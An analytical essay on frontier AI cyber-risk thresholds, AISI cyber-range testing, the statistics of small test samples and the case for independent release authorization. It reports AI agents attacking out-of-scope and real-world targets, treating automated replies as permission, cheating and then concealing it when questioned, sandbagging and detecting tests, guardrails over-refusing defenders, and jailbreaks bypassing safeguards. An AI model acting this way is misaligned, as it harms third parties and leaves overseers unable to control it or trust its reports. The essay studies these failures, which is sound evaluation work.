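| Anthropic, Cyber Operations | "The ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for example by "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains" | Nothing specific, because the Responsible Scaling Policy in force since July 2026 has no cyber threshold |

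These commitments require different kinds of evidence. An assessor can check much of OpenAI's wording for High by testing the model, without estimating how many attackers exist. Google's wording refers to "additional expected harm", so an assessor who took it literally would have to work through the whole chain in the invented example and choose a baseline. The Forum still classes Google's wording as a capability threshold.

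Companies' policies can also impose different duties for the same model. Claude Mythos Preview's work on the FreeBSD flaw seems to fit OpenAI's High level, but Anthropic's current policy does not require a specific response to such an ability. Anthropic still restricted access to the model more tightly than OpenAI's High level would have required.

Most of these thresholds concern unskilled attackers. The Forum acknowledges that the frameworks contain little about well-resourced expert groups, which could do the most damage. Microsoft's framework is a partial exception because its Critical level also covers a model that helps such experts carry out novel strategies against hardened targets. The Forum also leaves open how to compare a little help for thousands of novices with a lot of help for one group planning a huge attack.

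### OpenAI's classifications, from High to Critical

OpenAI first runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for closer study by experts. OpenAI decides the capability level by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, not by test scores alone. It treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

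By December 2025 OpenAI was planning as if every new model might reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* reports that in January chief executive Sam Altman announced that forthcoming Codex updates would be the first to reach that level. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High. The model's system card described this as a precaution, so the classification did not mean that OpenAI had shown that the model met the definition.

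OpenAI took a similar approach to GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It cited internal evaluations and expert assessments but published no scores, so outsiders could not check the finding. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model with tools.

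On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and published more of its evidence in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently. During that test Astra found and used two zero-days. In separate expert-led work, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when a hardened browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

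This evidence clearly shows zero-day discovery and exploitation, which ExploitBench alone could not have shown. But it does not demonstrate every part of OpenAI's Critical threshold. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, while the published examples cover browser software and one operating system. It also requires the model to work without human intervention, whereas the September announcement uses the looser phrase "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI may well have stronger evidence that it cannot safely publish. These gaps would matter more if the decision had been that Astra was harmless, because a mistaken Critical label mostly wastes time and money.

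In November OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical. The model is a version of Astra trained for authorized vulnerability research, so a lower rating would have been hard to explain. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that it scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting specified flaws, against 32.1% for its predecessor, which OpenAI had rated High. OpenAI also credits the model with helping to exploit hundreds of previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel. These results come from OpenAI and have had little independent verification so far. The kernel exploits are stronger evidence of zero-day ability than a benchmark score, but researchers directed at least some of the work, so they don't show what the model can do alone.

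### Vague, self-set and movable

The wording leaves a lot of room for judgement. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that companies have not agreed on what counts as "significant" uplift or which security practices make a target well protected. The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI doesn't say how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The same problem appears with Astra. OpenAI listed the safeguards it considers necessary for Critical capabilities. It reported, for example, that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not say what rate would have been too low for release.

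The best defence of loose wording is that exact scores go out of date. If OpenAI had defined Critical by an ExploitBench score, it would have had to decide whether a possibly contaminated 100% counted. Loose wording also let the company use its judgement to act in February and August before it had proof. But the same discretion would let a company under commercial pressure wait for more evidence. A company could address this more serious part of the objection to loose wording by publishing in advance how well its safeguards must perform, while keeping its capability definition flexible.

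Each company also sets the thresholds for its own products, which is awkward, and legal requirements have done little to sharpen OpenAI's definitions. OpenAI would reply that it now has to describe its practices in relation to the law. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how those practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The new document's description of cyber offence includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which again leaves the company to decide what is significant. Companies are no longer the only ones setting thresholds, since the US government has its own classified benchmark for identifying covered frontier models.

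On 30 November OpenAI proposed thresholds that all developers would share. Its *People must remain in control of the future* suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text, together with other evaluations. Shared thresholds would put a cautious company at less of a disadvantage, since it would no longer be alone in stopping. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that the proposal names nobody to verify compliance and sets no consequence for a breach. OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also measures general ability, so for cyber risk it would have some of the weakness of a computing-power threshold.

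Companies can also change thresholds as models approach them. In 2025 OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels from its framework because they had played no operational role. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another critique from that year, argues that these levels had helped outsiders see how close a model was to danger. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. By August 2026 it was rewriting the document as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Yet on 1 September it classified Astra using the 2025 definition of Critical, apparently before it had published the update.

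The changes OpenAI has described since then add requirements. By November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and another before outside release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A ban on all revision would have blocked these additions too, and a rule written in 2023 or 2025 could not have anticipated everything that went wrong in 2026. Revision is risky when it favours a model already in development. A company could remove most of that risk by judging each model under the rules in force when its training began, unless the newer rules are stricter.

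## Adversarial testing

In adversarial testing, people act as attackers and try to make an AI system do what its owner wants to prevent. For a dual-use security capability, testers need to find out what the model can do with its safeguards off, whether a determined person can get past the safeguards when they are on, and whether the model stays within its authorized scope when an honest user gives it a legitimate task.

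Tests of ability, safeguards and scope need different set-ups. To measure ability, testers switch the safeguards off, because a model that refuses a task looks the same as one that can't do it. To measure safeguards, they leave the safeguards on and act as criminals would. To check scope, they give the model an ordinary task with stated limits and see whether it crosses them without being asked to.

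A new model can improve on one measure of safety and get worse on another. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. But when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave both models simulated security work, Astra completed attacks on software outside its scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). If both findings are right, Astra is harder for criminals to misuse but, at least in that simulation, more likely to attack out-of-scope software when its user intends no harm.

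A good result on a scope test doesn't protect against a malicious user. If the user lists a hospital's servers as the permitted targets, a model that follows its instructions will attack the hospital. A weak model can also pass a scope test only because it lacks the skill to attack other targets. GPT-5.5 completed no out-of-scope attacks in AISI's simulation, perhaps because it followed its instructions or because it couldn't complete such an attack.

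The safeguards overlap somewhat. AISI switched off Astra's cyber classifiers for the scope test, and OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this kind of activity whether or not a user asked for it. But developers lift some of those safeguards for vetted defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The model's own tendency to stay within scope matters more for these users, so a scope test is especially relevant to them.

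### The institute's cyber ranges

AISI measures ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. An agent gets a goal, such as taking over the network, and works towards it for many hours without help.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

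AISI then received a later version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had never finished Cooling Tower, but that showed little about its skill with industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network before reaching that equipment.

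In both ranges, the agent started with network access, nobody was defending the network, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

A harder range, Zero Energy, took AISI five months to build. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes it as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The US security company SpecterOps helped design it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. The network's corporate, management and research systems are separate, and its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, dedicated machines for administrators and automated defences on individual computers. The goal was administrative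 control of the research systems. AISI planted no route to it and gave the models no hints.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December it announced that two had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all of its runs.

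GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These costs would hardly deter a criminal group, but it would still need to obtain a model without its safeguards.

A misconfigured router in the range gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. They could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, although they still had no login credentials. If GPT-5.6 Sol started from the same position, as seems likely, the error doesn't explain why it failed where the newer models succeeded. But the runs can't show that Astra would have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test the outside and inside starting positions separately in the next version.

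Other conditions helped the models. AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest patches. No human or AI team responded to intrusions. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organizations now rely on cloud services. But it had no neglected old machines, which real attackers often find useful. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the network may be more secure than many live company networks, Infosecurity Magazine reports. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided. He also warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, or that it can evade a capable security team.

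Success on a cyber range doesn't translate directly into real-world attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts a sceptical argument about the earlier models: GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on various cyber benchmarks, yet its launch brought no catastrophe. This is a fair objection to treating a benchmark score as a forecast, but a weaker one to treating it as a measure of ability, since safeguards and monitoring restrict what a public user can do with the model, and an attacker also has to find a way into the target and avoid its defenders.

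### What ten runs can establish

A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts could easily have a true success rate of 15% or 50%. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, the model would succeed three or more times in about 2.5% of such experiments. If it were 65%, the model would succeed three or fewer times about as often. Results this extreme would be even rarer at true rates outside the interval.

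The table applies the same calculation to the other results.

| Range | Model | Successful runs | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
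| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

Mythos Preview's successes on The Last Ones rose from 3 to 6 between versions, but the intervals overlap widely. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about a quarter of such comparisons. The better evidence of improvement is that the later version also finished Cooling Tower. The Zero Energy results are clearer, because the lower bound of every interval is above 70%. If GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run is counted as a failure, its lower bound is still 62%.

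GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy is stronger evidence of a low success rate if AISI ran the model many times. A model with a true success rate of *p* fails all *n* independent runs with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of roughly 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. A model that failed all 100 runs could therefore still have a success rate of up to about 3%. The approximation is too high for very small *n*, but the exact limit is still 22% after 12 failures and 63% after three.

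The same rule applies when tests find no harmful events. A model that stays in scope in 1,000 test runs may still leave it 0.3% of the time, which would mean 3,000 violations over a million uses. GPT-5.5's clean record in AISI's scope simulation should be read with the same caution. If it came from 50 runs, for example, the true violation rate could be 6%, about what AISI measured for GPT-5.6 Sol.

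Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* that OpenAI announced the model in November 2026, claiming that it keeps more closely to its permitted scope. If, for illustration, a model of this kind went out of scope in only 0.07% of its runs, 100,000 comparable runs would still produce about 70 violations. To support a rate that low, testers would need about 4,300 runs without a single violation.

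The word "comparable" matters in that calculation. GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test and into a platform where developers share AI models. Training on a known failure is sensible, but a low violation rate in tests that resemble the training is weaker evidence of how the model will behave on a customer's network, where the boundaries may be different or badly described.

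All these calculations assume that runs are independent and that future conditions resemble the test. Repeating Zero Energy 12 times gives a good estimate of how GPT-6.2 Astra does on Zero Energy, but even 1,000 repetitions would sample only one network. Results from other testers on other tasks help more. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's average success on a test of complete attacks was 59%, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also clearly ahead on challenges involving real software and hardware, with success rates of 63% on those labelled Easy, 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard, against 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. Both did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so the labels are evidently a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

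More runs would narrow the intervals, but slowly, because halving the width takes about four times as many runs. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would be 21% to 40%. For GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, 100 runs at the median price would cost about $17,000, which is little for a government. They would also take over 1,500 hours of running time. AISI can run several copies at once, but each copy is another hacking agent that someone has to contain. AISI has published a tool, optstop, that continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise enough.

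### Attacking the safeguards

Testers who fail to break a system can always try something else, so the result of a safeguard test is best stated as hours of effort. In December 2025, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that the time the institute's testers took to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The testers still found some way to bypass every system they tested.

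The time needed to break a model's safeguards has not reliably grown from hours to days. In May 2026 The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that AISI's testers had recently got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. AISI's team is among the most practised in the world, and most criminals would take longer to do the same work. But in February AISI had described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a program does most of the searching, an attacker needs patience and computing power more than skill.

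Averages can mislead here as well. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate in OpenAI's jailbreak tests means 8.5% of the requests got through. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since the same trick may keep failing or keep working. A persistent attacker may also attract attention, and OpenAI makes the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts that look risky. So the outcome depends on whether OpenAI notices the attacker before an attempt works, which a refusal rate measured on a fixed set of requests can't show.

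OpenAI also repeats jailbreaks from earlier testing to make sure they no longer work. This is useful because a later change to a model can make an old jailbreak work again. But it tests only known attacks, and a determined attacker will look for new ones.

Testers should also count mistaken refusals. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that during the July incident, the guardrails of US models blocked Hugging Face staff who were trying to analyse the attack, so they turned to an open-weight Chinese model. A safeguard test with only malicious requests would have recorded those refusals as successes.

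### Leaving the authorized scope

AISI placed the models in a security test whose simulated environment included internet targets. Astra sometimes attacked these targets to complete its task. Some of its instructions were ambiguous, so AISI rewrote them to state that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on the simulated internet targets.

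Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The requests are encouraging because a company could use them to have a person review attacks before they happen. But the company would have to make sure that someone answers and that the model cannot proceed without explicit approval.

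The institute already had evidence that such conduct also occurred outside simulations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine evaluation in July 2026 in which agents had to solve a cyber range with access to the real internet. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but a human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but conceded that several of the actions had nearly succeeded.

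Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These results show that the behaviour is possible, but the percentages are poor estimates of how often it would happen elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used what earlier agents had left behind, and OpenAI (2026) says that this happened in GPT-5.6 Sol's run. Most of the actions also belonged to one sustained line of activity by one agent.

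AISI's set-up was partly responsible. The instructions listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but set no rules for using the internet, which AISI had opened so that the agents could download tools. AISI had thought such rules unnecessary for models with alignment training. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. This doesn't fully explain what happened, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed.

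Smaller violations are common. In a separate review published that July, AISI looked for cheating, which it defines as an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action taken to achieve the task's goal. Every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When testers asked about the cheating afterwards, the models often failed to disclose it, so an operator can't rely on the agent's own account of what it did.

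Cheating also makes ability harder to measure. A model that reaches the goal by a forbidden shortcut hasn't demonstrated the skill the test was meant to measure, although it has demonstrated another that may be just as worrying. Testers need to read the record of what the model did before they count the run as a success.

### What the tests miss

Most errors in a capability test make the model look weaker than it is. AISI's suite of shorter hacking tasks normally allows 2.5 million tokens per task, to compare models over time. With that limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Without the limit, it also succeeded on every attempt at the sixth. On The Last Ones, performance was still improving at 100 million tokens. In July, AISI warned in a research briefing that low-budget tests may understate cyber risk and that "the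 most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

AISI treats its results as a minimum. Better tools around the model and a skilled person to guide it could raise them further. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker on Zero Energy, which may be more relevant for a criminal group. Tests can also be too easy to show a strong model's limits. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's short suite, and there were only six of those, so AISI could no longer tell where their ability ended.

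Human testers can underestimate the flaws they find in the same way. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that CAISI at first thought neither could be exploited. After studying them further, its team combined them with a way of hijacking the agent to produce an attack that worked about half the time.

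AISI names as the main limitation of its scope simulation the possibility that a model behaves differently because it recognizes a test. A model that suspects a test might behave more carefully, which would make 29.2% too low an estimate for real use, or less carefully because it has concluded that no real people are involved, which would make the estimate too high. AISI also found mixed evidence on how far the agent in the July incident believed that it was in a fictional scenario.

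Models may deliberately underperform on capability tests, which is known as sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarizes AISI's position at the end of 2025, which was that models can sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but that there was no evidence yet of them doing so spontaneously. Hiding the signs of a test is hard. In April 2026 AISI placed an open-source agent in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from other systems, and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. Testers can make simulations more convincing, and they can also observe the model in ordinary use, where there is less to suggest a test.

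Time also limits testing. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successful runs on Zero Energy would take almost three weeks at the median length if done one after another. A developer that gives testers two weeks before launch effectively limits the number of runs, unless testers can run many copies at once. The model may also change in the meantime. AISI got different results within weeks from two versions of Mythos Preview that had the same name. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, after the December announcement, OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version of its model and that the released version had stricter safeguards. An ability test with safeguards off can't confirm that those safeguards work, so someone has to test the released version with them on.

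Outside testers depend on developers for much of their access. AISI could switch off the cyber classifiers because the companies treat it as a trusted partner. Researchers with only a public account can study the safeguards but cannot cleanly measure the model's underlying ability. OpenAI describes its agreements with AISI and CAISI as voluntary, so a developer could in principle end the cooperation or offer less time and weaker access. Published results are easier to interpret when testers state who chose the model version, the time limit and the level of access.

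### Tests that are themselves dangerous

Testing a model with open internet access and without classifiers reveals more of what it can do, but also makes the test hazardous. In July, these conditions let AISI's agents reach people who had nothing to do with the test. The agents used access that AISI had deliberately given them, and AISI stresses that none escaped from its sandbox. The institute had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reassess it soon enough as the models improved.

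The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but AISI did not notice it until 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic. Three days is a long time for a capable hacking agent to work unobserved, and nobody had built monitoring to watch the evaluation itself as it ran. After the alert, staff stopped the related evaluations and isolated the machines within about an hour.

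AISI staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation instead of getting it by default. The institute is adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, and monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen. It also wants evaluators to assume that a capable model may attempt actions outside its scope, so that containment never depends on the model staying within it. After this incident and the misconfigured test at its contractor Irregular, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope, stop conditions and incident notification with outside testers.

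These precautions make tests less realistic, since an agent without the internet can't look things up or download tools as a real attacker would. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI ran Zero Energy offline and monitored the models separately to keep them inside the test. The lack of internet access probably made the task harder, while the router error made it easier, and nobody has measured either effect. The router error exposed only more of a simulated network, but the same mistake on a connected range could have exposed someone else's network.

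## Independent authorization: the idea and the arguments

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the people who approve a model's release work for the company that made it. Independent authorization would give someone else the power to refuse. It has three conditions. The decider must be separate from the developer and not depend on it for money. The decider must see enough evidence to judge the risk, including results the developer would rather not publish. The decision must be binding, so the planned use cannot begin until the decider agrees.

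The body that decides need not be a government agency. A law could give the job to licensed private bodies, or insurers could do it if companies could not operate without insurance. The federal authority to operate meets every condition except the first, because the official who signs it works for the agency that wants the system.

Several other kinds of outside scrutiny leave the developer free to go ahead. Testing produces evidence, as when AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra on its Zero Energy range, but AISI had no power to stop the model's release. An audit compares conduct with a rule, as in the yearly check of whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. Certification is a statement that something meets a standard. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) points out that a company can hold a certificate from the international standards body ISO, which shows that it followed certain procedures,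 and still run an unsafe system. Notification means telling an authority something without waiting for its consent. For example, Anthropic has proposed that developers report critical safety incidents to a government agency within 15 days. Advice is a recommendation that the developer may reject, and OpenAI wants CAISI, the US government's testing centre, to give such advice before a release. Any of these can inform an authorization, and a certificate becomes one if the law forbids operation without it.

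### The argument and its weak points

The case for independent authorization has five premises:

1. Much of the harm from a dangerous security capability would fall on people outside the company.
2. The developer gains from releasing it.
3. The developer's judgement of the risk is therefore biased.
4. An outside body can judge the risk well enough.
5. The delays and mistakes that come with outside review are worth bearing.

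The first three premises could all be true even if no competent outsider existed, so most of the serious disagreement concerns the last two.

Liability for harm to outsiders would give a company a reason to be careful, but only up to a point, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company worth $100 billion would make $2 billion from a release that carries a 1% chance of a $500 billion disaster. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $1 billion, so it comes out ahead while everyone together, including the company, can expect to lose $3 billion. Victims would also have to show that the model made the difference in an attack that someone else carried out. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security + Technology paper examining OpenAI's policy proposals, Khan (2026) adds that liability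 after a catastrophe does not undo it.

Restraint can also be profitable, which complicates the second premise. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the first main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, notes that an index provider was adding the stock on the same day, which forces some funds to buy it, so the rise is weak evidence that investors rewarded the delay. The post also cites Anthropic's prospectus, which warned investors that safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors and cost it revenue. That warning is better evidence of the company's incentives than one day's share price, because false statements in a prospectus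 carry legal risk.

A developer's interest in the outcome doesn't prove its judgement wrong. OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical before its published evidence covered every part of the definition, which a company that plays down risk would be unlikely to do. But outsiders cannot tell a biased decision from a sound one while the developer both selects the evidence and decides. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm when its training pause began or will end, since the company set the original date and alone decides when its security is good enough. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, so its complaint is about verification. An outside official would be biased too, probably towards refusal, because people blame officials for approving something that leads to disaster but rarely notice the protection they lose when approval is delayed.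 A duty to give reasons and a right of appeal can limit this bias but not remove it.

#### Can an outside body judge well enough?

Few people in government can evaluate a frontier model. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, and expects the main shortage to be experts, whom AI companies also want to hire. But there are only about five frontier developers to review, and a reviewer doesn't need to be able to build a model to require developers to prove their case. AISI has shown that a government body can test the strongest models in depth, though its failed forecast about Zero Energy also shows how wrong such a body can be.

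An agency that hires from AI companies will employ people who may want to return to them. Industry can also influence the agency's tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to work out some of its methods with developers and to use measurements they supply. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous, and recommends published methods, independent validation and final authorship by the public body. This advice is sound but harder to follow for cyber tests, because publishing the tasks could help attackers and let developers train on them.

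Politicians are another source of pressure, since a government could refuse a critic's model and approve an ally's. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Anthropic's plans. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaint that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch. The complaint is only partly fair, because Anthropic's June proposal included options for making the agency go to court, limiting it to listed violations and holding equally capable models to the same standards. But Congress could omit all of these, and secret tests would make equal treatment hard to prove. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by thezvi, quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who thinks that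 mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency would keep evaluation from becoming a licensing regime, and that the White House's classified process makes such a regime more likely. Ball regards licensing as the danger, but a supporter of licensing has just as much reason to want open procedures, because a developer that fails a secret test cannot show that a rival passed with the same score.

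#### Is review worth its costs?

Let *p* be the share of proposed releases that are dangerous, *s* the share of those that the reviewer stops, and *f* the share of safe releases that the reviewer wrongly refuses. Let *H* be the harm from a dangerous release, *B* the benefit lost through a wrongful refusal and *D* the average cost of delay for each application. Review is worth having when

*p* × *s* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B* + *D*

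Suppose that 10% of releases are dangerous, and that the reviewer stops 80% of those and wrongly refuses 10% of the safe ones. If each wrongful refusal costs $1 billion and the average delay costs $200 million, the expected cost of review is $290 million per release. Review then pays for itself if a dangerous release would do more than about $3.6 billion of harm. OpenAI's definition of severe harm begins far above that figure, so review would easily be justified for a capability that could cause such harm, but might not be for a modest coding assistant. With these figures, halving the delay would save more than eliminating wrongful refusals.

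The delay also harms defenders. Commey's model suggests that organizations that would struggle to find a substitute lose the most when a laboratory withholds its AI model. Because authorization applies to a stated use, an authorizer can reduce this loss by approving narrow uses early, such as letting the maintainers of important software use a model before anyone else.

Rivals who ignore the rule reduce its benefit. If half the harm would happen anyway because attackers would turn to another model, the harm from a dangerous release must be twice as large to justify the review. A national law would bind every developer that sells in the country, so careful companies would no longer lose customers there to careless ones, but it would not bind a foreign laboratory that publishes its weights. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according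 to WPXI. If he is right, refusing to authorize a model would give defenders some months to repair their software but would not stop others from developing the same capability.

Review could also protect large companies from new competitors. Le Pogam argues that rules for laboratories with large legal teams let those laboratories write the rules. Anthropic's proposal would exempt small developers, because it covers only companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. But a growing company eventually reaches any such threshold. Khan compares the evaluations and audits in OpenAI's plan to a tollbooth at the threshold, and observes that the plan does not specify who pays. Public funding for reviews would remove some of the burden, while leaving that burden to each applicant would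 favour companies that already have large compliance departments.

### What makes approval work for aircraft and drugs

Amodei takes the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as his model. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports his view that AI models, like aircraft, should pass technical inspections before release. In the United States, a manufacturer needs the FAA's approval for an aircraft's design, and each aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate. An airliner's structure must withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service for at least three seconds, and everyone in a full cabin must be able to leave through half of the exits within 90 seconds. The design then stays largely fixed, and significant changes need fresh approval, so evidence about one aircraft applies to others of the same design. Airlines and manufacturers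 report failures, and the FAA can order repairs to a whole fleet or ground it.

A drug is even more stable, because it is one substance made by an approved process. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally expects controlled trials, which compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't. After approval, the maker must report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days of learning of them. This follow-up is essential because trials can miss side effects. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a later trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

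Frontier AI is not a stable product, since new tools or better elicitation can make last month's approval misleading. It also lacks agreed tests. Khan notes that even cyber capability has no agreed evaluation method, and AISI's hardest range contained a router error that changed what its results meant. Unlike the wind an aircraft wing must withstand, attackers also study a model's safeguards and adapt to them.

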